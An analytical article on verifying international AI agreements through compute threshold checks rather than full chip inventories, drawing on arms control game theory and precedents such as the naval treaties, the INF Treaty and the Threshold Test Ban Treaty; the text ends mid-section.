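# Verifying Only Threshold Crossings Rather Than Full Inventories in AI Agreements

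## What a threshold check asks and what a full inventory tells

In the verification of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold check shows only whether a quantity, usually the amount of computing used to train one AI model, exceeds an agreed limit. A full inventory is a declared and inspected account of all the chips that an agreement covers, with their numbers and locations. An absence check establishes that a prohibited activity is not taking place. No such agreement binds the leading AI powers, though researchers have drafted several. The choice matters because monitoring that proves compliance can also give a rival information to use against the monitored state.

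The drafts concentrate on computing power because it is easier to count than talent or ideas. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run together for months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable, that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and that outsiders may be able to check it without seeing proprietary details. The study also warns that the link between computing power and capability has weakened as developers find other ways to improve their models.

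### Operations, chips and limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erben and colleagues calculate it from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres. Its peak speed is close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format standard for training. Real training runs reach only 20 to 60 per cent of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. At 40 per cent, one H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Ten thousand of them perform 4×10^18 per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 20 per cent the same run would take 58 days, and at 60 per cent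 19 days. At 40 per cent, 1,000 chips would need about 290 days, and 100,000 chips less than three.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Chips like the H100 typically run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the parties to an agreement would have to agree on the number format before they could convert a count of chips into FLOP.

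Developers can also estimate training compute from the model itself. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, against 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Estimates from hardware and from parameters normally agree to within a factor of two. Both use confidential information, but the hardware estimate requires chip numbers and running times, while the parameter estimate requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which Erben and colleagues consider more sensitive.

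An agreement can set a run limit, which caps the training compute of one model, or a facility limit, which caps the computing capacity at one site in H100-equivalents or FLOP per second. A site with 10,000 H100s can stay within a facility limit of that size indefinitely and still pass a run limit of 10^25 FLOP in the fifth week of training. An inspector could check the facility limit by counting chips on a single visit, but checking the run limit requires knowing what those chips did over time.

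*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Four, all from 2025, set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four concentrate on verification methods and do not set numerical limits. In the table, activities above a strict limit are forbidden, and licensing or monitoring begins at the lower tier.

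| Proposal | Strict run limit | Strict limit on processing speed | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model | None | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second |
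| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The strict run limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Ten thousand H100s would reach the lowest in under three days and the highest, 10^27, in about eight years. If the speed limits paired with these run limits apply to peak speed at one site, Miotti and colleagues would allow about 10,000 H100s there, which would need those eight years to break the 10^27 limit. Aguirre's figure would allow about 100,000 H100s, which could break it in about 290 days. Erben and colleagues say a large training run usually lasts two to four months and think it unlikely that one will ever exceed a year. Under the tighter speed limit, then, checking the size of a site would largely replace checking its training runs, at least for runs that stay on one site.

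### One country under three designs

A hypothetical country owns 400,000 H100-equivalents at twelve sites, the largest of which holds 90,000. Its biggest training run of the past year used 6×10^26 FLOP, and it has signed an agreement that limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP.

Under a full inventory, the country's rival receives the total, the twelve addresses and the number of chips at each. The rival can work out that the whole stock, running together, could reach the limit in about 72 days, and which site would be the greatest loss in a war. It can also use next year's list to work out how fast the country is building. Some of this information is already public in the real world. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but the facilities it has identified house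 only 15 per cent of the total. The main thing a rival would learn from an inventory is therefore probably where the chips are.

The agreement is about what the country trained, but a list of its chips shows only what it could train. The list directly shows whether the country is within a facility limit. It can show compliance with a limit on training runs only if the country's whole stock of chips is too small to exceed that limit, which is not the case here.

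A threshold check shows the rival only that none of the country's training runs exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The rival cannot tell whether the largest run used 6×10^26 FLOP or 10^24, or whether the country trained anything at all. It also doesn't learn where the country's chips are or how many there are, and a country with a fortieth of the hardware would have produced the same result.

An absence check would apply if the agreement also barred AI work at one of the twelve sites, a weather-simulation centre with 20,000 chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes how an operator might prove compliance in such a case. The chips issue receipts for every simulation they run in a month, and the operator combines these into one statement that the chips did no AI work. The rival learns that the site complied that month, but nothing about the weather models.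 The rival must still know that the site exists. A nationwide ban would avoid naming the site, but the check would then have to cover every site in the country. An absence check also requires the banned activity to be defined so that a device or an inspector can recognise it, and even one short run is a breach.

### Result and access

The comparison so far covers only the result, which is what the other side learns from a check. Access, meaning what inspectors or devices must see to produce that result, can be very wide even when the result is a single word.

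Showing that a few runs were permitted does not prove that no run exceeded the limit. Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which the developer verifies all the workloads in its data centres, showing that none contributed to a forbidden run and that the operations add up to the data centres' full capacity. In the imaginary country, 400,000 chips at 4×10^14 useful operations per second yield about 5×10^27 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP in that year, the unexplained remainder must stay below a fifth of the total. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it must stay below 0.2 per cent. Both checks produce only a yes or no, but the lower limit requires accounting for practically every hour of every chip.

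Compute accounting also starts from a figure for total capacity, which is a large part of what a full inventory records. A threshold check based on compute accounting doesn't report that figure, but verifiers still need access to it. They also need a record of how the chips were used, and Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard declarations of how a state uses its chips as more sensitive than declarations of which chips it owns. On that view, a threshold check may require more sensitive information than a full inventory does. Baker and colleagues propose to handle this with technology that lets a state demonstrate compliance without leaking secrets such as model weights, the learned values that make up a trained model. Fixed, pre-programmed tests could do this. Human testers could ask follow-up questions, but it would be harder to keep them from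 learning too much.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that an operator can show either that its chips did not take part in a large training run or that they could not have. For the second, they suggest putting chips in small groups with restricted outside connections. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange results, so slow enough connections between groups would make a large run impractical. Inspectors could then check the wiring without examining the workloads, but the slower connections would also apply to all the operator's permitted work.

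For chips without such restrictions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, lists several options in its *Summary* of that paper. Operators could keep logs for later audit. Verifiers could re-run a fraction of the recorded work on hardware that both sides trust, or sort workloads by their power draw and network traffic. Sorting workloads this way looks the least intrusive, but it becomes much more effective if verifiers first get temporary access to sample workloads to learn which patterns come from permitted work.

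### A rule that a crossing sets off

The European Union already has a rule triggered by a compute threshold, though it binds companies rather than states. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the crossing or of learning that it will happen. Crossing the threshold is legal but brings further duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

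The notification contains far more than the fact that the threshold was crossed. Article 52 calls for the information needed to demonstrate the crossing. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), call for an estimate of the compute and the method used to produce it. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify just before training starts and include chip counts, expected efficiency, planned duration and a timeline. The public sees much less. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk and must protect trade secrets when it does so.

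The guidelines also show how much a threshold depends on its definitions. They allow estimates to differ from the true figure by up to 30 per cent, so a run reported at 8×10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the line. They count the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data, even data it later discards, but exclude failed experiments. Erben and colleagues would treat generating such data as closer to preparing a dataset than to training. Two honest governments could therefore give different answers about the same run unless their agreement specified whether to count that computing. The EU rule also begins with self-reporting. Erben and colleagues concede that a regulator can find inconsistencies by comparing a provider's own figures with one another, but cannot reliably detect fraud without access to the hardware.

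Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass it within months.

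### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that a threshold check could verify, such as a cap on training runs or facility size. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).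 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

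## Why monitoring can defeat an agreement both sides want

Washington and Beijing may not want the same limit, or any limit. But even two governments that would both gain from a limit may find no way to check it that both can accept. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain how this happens in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start from the fact that arms races are wasteful. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals could save the money they would spend on an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would have produced. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why rivals rarely do this, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access.

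States often refuse inspections, they argue, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as the weak points of the base they are visiting. The access needed to prove compliance can therefore threaten a state's security. They call this the transparency–security tradeoff and find it in the disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms conferences between the world wars, and the Cold War negotiations that led to the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They chose these cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases support the claim that the tradeoff has blocked agreements but don't show how often.

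### A game between two states

In the model, state A tries to stop state B from acquiring a new weapon while the two bargain over a dispute. In each period, A can make B an offer or end the game with a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to allow monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict. After accepting, B can secretly spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ.

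If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A may still detect it. When B is closed, A has only unilateral monitoring, such as spies and satellites, and detects the failed attempt with probability τ(closed). When B is open and allows inspections, overflights or reports, the probability is τ(open), which is at least as high.

Openness also affects what each side could expect from a conflict. Let WA and WB stand for the value of a conflict to A and to B. Coe and Vaynman assume:

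WA(open) ≥ WA(closed) > WA(armed)

WB(armed) > WB(closed) ≥ WB(open)

"Armed" means B's attempt has succeeded. A does worst against an armed B. A may do better against an open B than a closed one, because monitoring may have shown A what to strike or whom to recruit. The gap between WA(open) and WA(closed) is what A gains in a conflict from having monitored B.

Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with this or starts a conflict (Proposition 1). B stays closed to deny A an advantage in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this secrecy does not hide B's intentions, since A already knows that B will try to arm. Even a state with nothing forbidden to hide can therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out, as Iraq did.

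### The floor on detection

Under an agreement, B gives up arming and A makes B more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the generosity stops. Proposition 2 gives the condition under which this works while B stays closed:

δ × [λ + τ(closed) × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δλ × [WB(armed) − VB]

Here δ is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to this one. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict and wasted spending, and VB is what B would have left if the agreement collapsed. The right-hand side is B's temptation, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

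The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The invented numbers below put this floor at 0.6.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Weight on the next period, δ | 0.9 |
| Cost of an attempt, k | 0.18 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, λ | 0.1 |
| Value of conflict to A while B is closed, WA(closed) | 6 |
| Value of conflict to B while B is closed, WB(closed) | 3.5 |
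| Value of conflict to B once armed, WB(armed) | 8.7 |

The two sides have 1/(1 − δ) = 10 to share. With these values, having no agreement leads to conflict, which leaves the two sides with 9.5 in total, so S is 0.5 and VB is 3.5. B's temptation is −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (8.7 − 3.5) = 0.288. The condition becomes 0.045 + 0.405τ ≥ 0.288, which holds when τ is at least 0.6, so A must catch at least six in ten failed attempts.

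If A's satellites and spies can do that alone, the agreement needs no inspections (Corollary 1). The floor is sensitive to the stakes. It would fall to 0.38 if arming were worth 7.7 to B rather than 8.7. If a conflict were more damaging and left A with 5.9 rather than 6, the agreement would prevent a larger loss, and the floor would fall to 0.48.

### The ceiling on openness

Where unilateral monitoring falls short of the floor, B can open up, and τ(open) replaces τ(closed) in the condition. Proposition 3 then adds a second condition:

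1 + δ × WA(open) − k + δ × [λ × WB(armed) + (1 − λ) × VB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided. The next term is what A could get by using what it has learned to start a conflict in the following period. The remaining terms are what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and then trying to arm. An agreement has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it, which is impossible if these amounts add up to more than the total. With the invented numbers, the condition holds if WA(open) is at most 6.18. Since A's value from conflict starts at 6, information that raises it by more than 3 per cent rules out an agreement.

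The ceiling is the highest level of openness that satisfies the condition. Coe and Vaynman call staying below it the security requirement. Above the ceiling, A would rather exploit what it knows than keep the agreement, so B foresees this and refuses to be that open.

If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, WA(open) would equal WA(closed) and there would be no ceiling. An agreement would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because B could open up until detection was likely enough, even if not certain (Corollary 2). This would hold even if B could arm quickly and A moved slowly, because with good enough monitoring A would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement. If inspectors learn more than whether B is arming, an agreement that relies on inspections exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling (Corollary 3).

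How fast A's advantage grows with detection depends on where inspectors have to go. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow, hard to disguise, and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small and quick and could be hidden at many military bases, so inspectors might need to see all of them. The largest AI training runs look more like material production because they are also big and slow. Later work on a trained model can be much smaller, so limiting it would probably require more intrusive checks.

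### Where a threshold check fits

The floor depends mainly on what B stands to gain by cheating and what both sides save by cooperating, while the ceiling depends on how the monitoring works. If A learns only that no training run exceeded the limit, reaching a given level of detection should add less to WA(open), which raises the ceiling. But a threshold check may also restrict how much detection is possible. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice could in principle bring τ(open) to 1, whereas a check that covers only agreed facts about agreed sites may leave it well below 1.

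The figures in the example below are again invented, and each combines cooperative and unilateral monitoring. The floor stays at 0.6, although under Proposition 3 leaked information can shift the floor too, by changing how A would punish cheating.

| Monitoring | Highest detection possible | Highest detection that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory inspections | 0.9 | 0.4 | No agreement |
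| Threshold check, stronger version | 0.6 | 0.7 | Agreement |
| Threshold check, weaker version | 0.5 | 0.7 | No agreement |

The inventory inspections detect cheating best of the three, but they fail because B would never allow them at the level A needs. The weaker threshold check is safe for B but fails because A would not trust it. It needs to catch more cheating, not reveal less, and it has room to reveal more, up to 0.7, if better detection requires that.

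Satellites and spies can detect some violations without the threshold check. If they caught 30 per cent, the check would need to catch 43 per cent of the rest to bring the total to 60 per cent. A government with good intelligence can therefore accept a weaker check than one without it.

The limit on what A can learn about B depends on what A's inspectors see as well as on the result they report. If they must read B's chip records to reach a one-word answer, they also learn what the records contain. The short answer therefore protects B only if A's inspectors cannot read the records directly.

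### A third party that reports only compliance

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could monitor B with all the access it needed and tell A only whether B was complying. If this worked, detection could go as high as necessary while WA(open) stayed equal to WA(closed), as in Corollary 2. For a compute limit, this would be a threshold check carried out by people.

They doubt that states would trust such a monitor. A state may suspect the monitor of taking sides and withholding evidence of cheating. In the model, that suspicion lowers τ(open), since A cannot rely on the monitor to report what it finds. The monitored state may fear that its rival will plant spies on the monitor's staff, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body in Iraq. Spies would raise WA(open) just as direct inspections do, and possibly by more, because B would have given more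 access to a monitor it thought was neutral.

If a device replaces the third party, the two sides no longer have to trust that party, but A must still believe that B has not tampered with the device, and B must believe that the device sends only the agreed answer. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, lists three factors that decide whether a new technology helps or hurts arms control, which are its effect on unilateral monitoring, its effect on concealment, and "demonstrable control over information". A technology that improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves spying.

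### High limits and total bans

Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A few hidden bombs add little to what a state with a hundred can already do, but a state's first few bombs change the balance of power. The smaller gain from cheating lowers both WB(armed) and the floor, as in the drop from 0.6 to 0.38 above.

If AI follows the same pattern, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would need less monitoring than a ban on training advanced models. A state that secretly trained with twice the permitted compute would have a somewhat better model than its rival, while a state that broke a ban might have the only advanced model. Exceeding a high limit also takes longer with a given stock of chips, so a single period of cheating is less likely to succeed.

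But a high limit also leaves states with more chips. The hypothetical country with twelve sites owns enough to pass 10^27 FLOP within a few months. A ban that led states to dismantle their largest data centres would remove that ability, and the slower rebuilding would lower λ. A ban that left the chips in place for other work would do neither, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller runs.

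The comparison with nuclear weapons also assumes that each further step beyond the limit brings a smaller advantage, which may not hold for AI. If the limit sits just below the point at which models can carry out AI research on their own, crossing it could bring a decisive advantage however high the limit is. A high limit therefore reduces the minimum monitoring needed only if a state would gain little from a violation it could plausibly hide.

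By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is so likely to end in war, loss of control or domestic tyranny that each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In the model, B's temptation would then be negative, and deterring it would require no monitoring. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside because a B that doesn't want the weapon needs no agreement. States might still want monitoring for reassurance. In one of the paper's examples, a state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If monitoring brought its estimate of the second risk below 10 per cent, it would hold back.

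That is a fairly undemanding standard, but it depends on how confident the state is that it would stay in control. If the state put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent, monitoring would have to bring the rival's chance below 1 per cent. Governments that see superintelligence mainly as a prize will need much more monitoring than those that see it mainly as a danger.

### Civilian uses of the same technology

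AI chips have far more civilian uses than nuclear warheads do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses affect arms control and separates two properties covered by the term "dual use". One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical features, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly they could convert civilian equipment to military use. When the two uses look alike, monitoring must be closer, and the floor is harder to reach.

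Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn about other weapons that rely on it, nearby equipment, or a country's capacity to produce more in wartime. They may also learn trade secrets. High integration therefore lowers the ceiling on how much inspection a country will accept.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies on both properties, some in more than one period, and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

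| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements faced few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements included intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from possible weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. US officials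 thought inspections were necessary but feared what the inspections would reveal.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that limits on AI face insurmountable problems because military and civilian systems will look alike except perhaps in their code, which states will not show to rivals. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, since others can see the effects of an action, though a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Their evidence for this forecast is indirect. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves. Most would have fallen in the dead zone, they say, but states also had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of past agreements on chips is weak evidence about whether one could work.

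A compute limit also avoids part of the difficulty. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP for everyone, an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a run of 2×10^27 FLOP served an army or a chatbot company. Size is easier to recognise than purpose, at least while large runs need large data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on this to argue that limits on superintelligence projects could succeed, though it accepts that limits on AI in general would probably fail. It reasons that such projects would be distinguishable from most civilian AI, and that a system nobody has built is not yet part of any economy. It adds that distributed or much more efficient training would weaken the argument.

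That addresses distinguishability better than integration. Superintelligence may have no users yet, but monitors would examine the chips that could train it, and those chips already have many users. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends keeping the largest training clusters apart from chips that run military AI, which would reduce what inspectors see by accident. This costs less for new data centres than for existing ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the largest AI computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology for much the same reason, since they are conspicuous industrial plants but may serve commercial and military customers at once.

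### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman treat arming as all or nothing, though they expect similar results with degrees of arming. For a compute limit, the size of a violation matters. A check might be almost certain to catch a run at ten times the limit but usually miss one at 1.1 times, so each size of violation has its own floor and detection rate. An agreement could survive poor detection of small violations if they brought little advantage.

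They also assume that A never receives a false alarm. They expect a modest rate of false alarms to change the results little, but a higher rate makes an agreement harder to sustain because B may be punished even when it complies. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the hypothetical country's twelve sites each had a monthly check with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the country would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. The parties would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it, which usually requires more access.

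In the main model, only B arms, and A learns immediately if B succeeds, because B is assumed to reveal its new strength in order to bargain with it. A state that had secretly trained a model might prefer to keep quiet and use it for further research. A would then have to detect the success itself. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and monitor each other. The results are similar, except that a tradeoff too severe for either state would prevent an agreement based on mutual inspection. The state with more secrets near its chips would therefore limit how much inspection the two could agree to.

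Finally, the model's floor stays constant as long as the stakes do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing. With each month, a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier in less time, so the other side would have less time to respond and more monitoring would be needed to deter it. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, so the pause eventually becomes unsustainable. In Gan's illustrative example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

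Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, while Coe and Vaynman treat those as negligible and count the harm to security instead. A threshold check that needs special hardware in every data centre could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

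## Earlier agreements that checked a limit while restricting information

Governments have tried for about a century to check limits on weapons without exposing everything around them. Some chose limits that spies could check from outside. Others let inspectors in but restricted what they could see, or built instruments that showed only pass or fail.

### Warships that spies could count

The main naval powers agreed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 to limit the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of their large warships. The treaties contained no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress, as Coe and Vaynman recount. Britain's Admiralty thought inspectors unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, because it expected to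 notice a large one and thought a small one would matter little. The limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade, while the same powers went on competing in other arms. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, which were much harder to monitor from outside. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription gave countries a reserve of trained men who did not appear in any count of soldiers. Inspections could have helped. British and French officials both thought that the Allies' close supervision of Germany's disarmament after the First World War had worked, and France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement.

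Britain refused inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. The minister in charge of the navy called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty considered some stocks dangerously low and thought the risk acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

Britain was particularly worried about what France, a friend, would learn. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and an inspection would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. The United States similarly feared that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were. These worries appear in internal government papers, where officials had little reason to invent a pretext, so they are good evidence that an inventory can harm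 a state that has broken no rule. Britain wanted to hide a shortage, and by the same logic, a government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe might resist a count as strongly as one with a hidden surplus.

Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an agreement much like the naval ones. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had privately decided against admitting Soviet inspectors to some American plants. By the time of the SALT I talks, both sides could use satellites to count missile silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. The agreement didn't need inspectors, but it left missiles outside launchers uncounted.

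### A sensor at the gate of a missile plant

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites alone could not show that all the missiles were gone. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles, but the Soviet Union refused. As an agreement came closer, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in American plants, including stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections, and the United States eventually withdrew its proposal because it could not accept such inspections itself.

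The most difficult site was a Soviet plant that produced both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile it allowed. The two had identical first stages and looked alike from outside. Inspectors who opened every canister leaving the plant would have found any SS-20, but they would also have learned the design of the SS-25.

The United States instead installed an X-ray scanner at the plant's exit. The second stages of the two missiles had different dimensions, so a partial image could show which missile was in the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a second instrument, which measured neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed and inspectors could identify the missile without seeing inside it.

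The scanner produced an image for its operators to interpret, rather than a yes-or-no result. The image therefore had to stay within the agreed size to protect the SS-25's secrets. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner was recording images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

The agreement came about partly because of better instruments and partly because Soviet political leaders had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder and waste. At one point Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside the missile plants, even though the United States wanted them only at the gates. The instruments improved and the leaders changed their minds in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much the scanner contributed.

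The treaty also relied on broader checks. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that treaties of this kind required each side to report the number, types and locations of all the weapons they limited. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors confirmed the initial reports, watched the missiles' destruction and made further visits at short notice. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates 31 arms control agreements on the number of checks, the depth of access and similar features. With the weights they chose, the INF Treaty scores 54 out of 100, the third-highest result.

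The treaty combined a full inventory of the banned missiles with restricted information about the permitted ones. The inventory was probably easier to accept because the missiles on it were soon to be destroyed. A list of AI chips still in use would remain sensitive for years.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Baker counts the INF system among those with no known major failure because the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, were discovered, though this did not save the treaty.

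### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on training compute, because it capped a measured quantity and permitted everything below the cap. Talks on banning underground tests had failed in 1963, partly over the number of inspections. In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed instead to limit each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

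In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could also have monitored a lower limit. The head of the US arms control agency had suggested 75 kilotons and Nixon first offered 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the higher figure was chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger weapons first.

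Each side could check the other's tests without seeing anything of the bomb. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and distant stations record them. Analysts first calculate a magnitude from the fastest waves, called P waves:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the height of the largest early wave, T is the duration of one cycle, and C corrects for distance. The analysts then work out the yield, q, from a second formula:

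magnitude = a + b × log(q) + bias correction

The United States derived the constants a and b from explosions of known yield, using its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces larger waves there. The bias correction allows for this difference. American scientists knew how large the effect could be, because an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 had looked like 300 kilotons when they applied the Nevada formula.

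When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests far above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. As a rough illustration, suppose the right correction was 0.35 magnitude units and b, the increase in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield, was 0.75 (the real constants were classified). Halving the correction would then make every Soviet test look 1.7 times as large as it was, so a legal 90-kiloton test would appear to break the limit.

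Besides this systematic error, each estimate had a random error, which analysts expressed as a factor. A factor of 2 means that 95 per cent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the factors in the table below. The last column can be calculated from these factors if all the remaining error is random.

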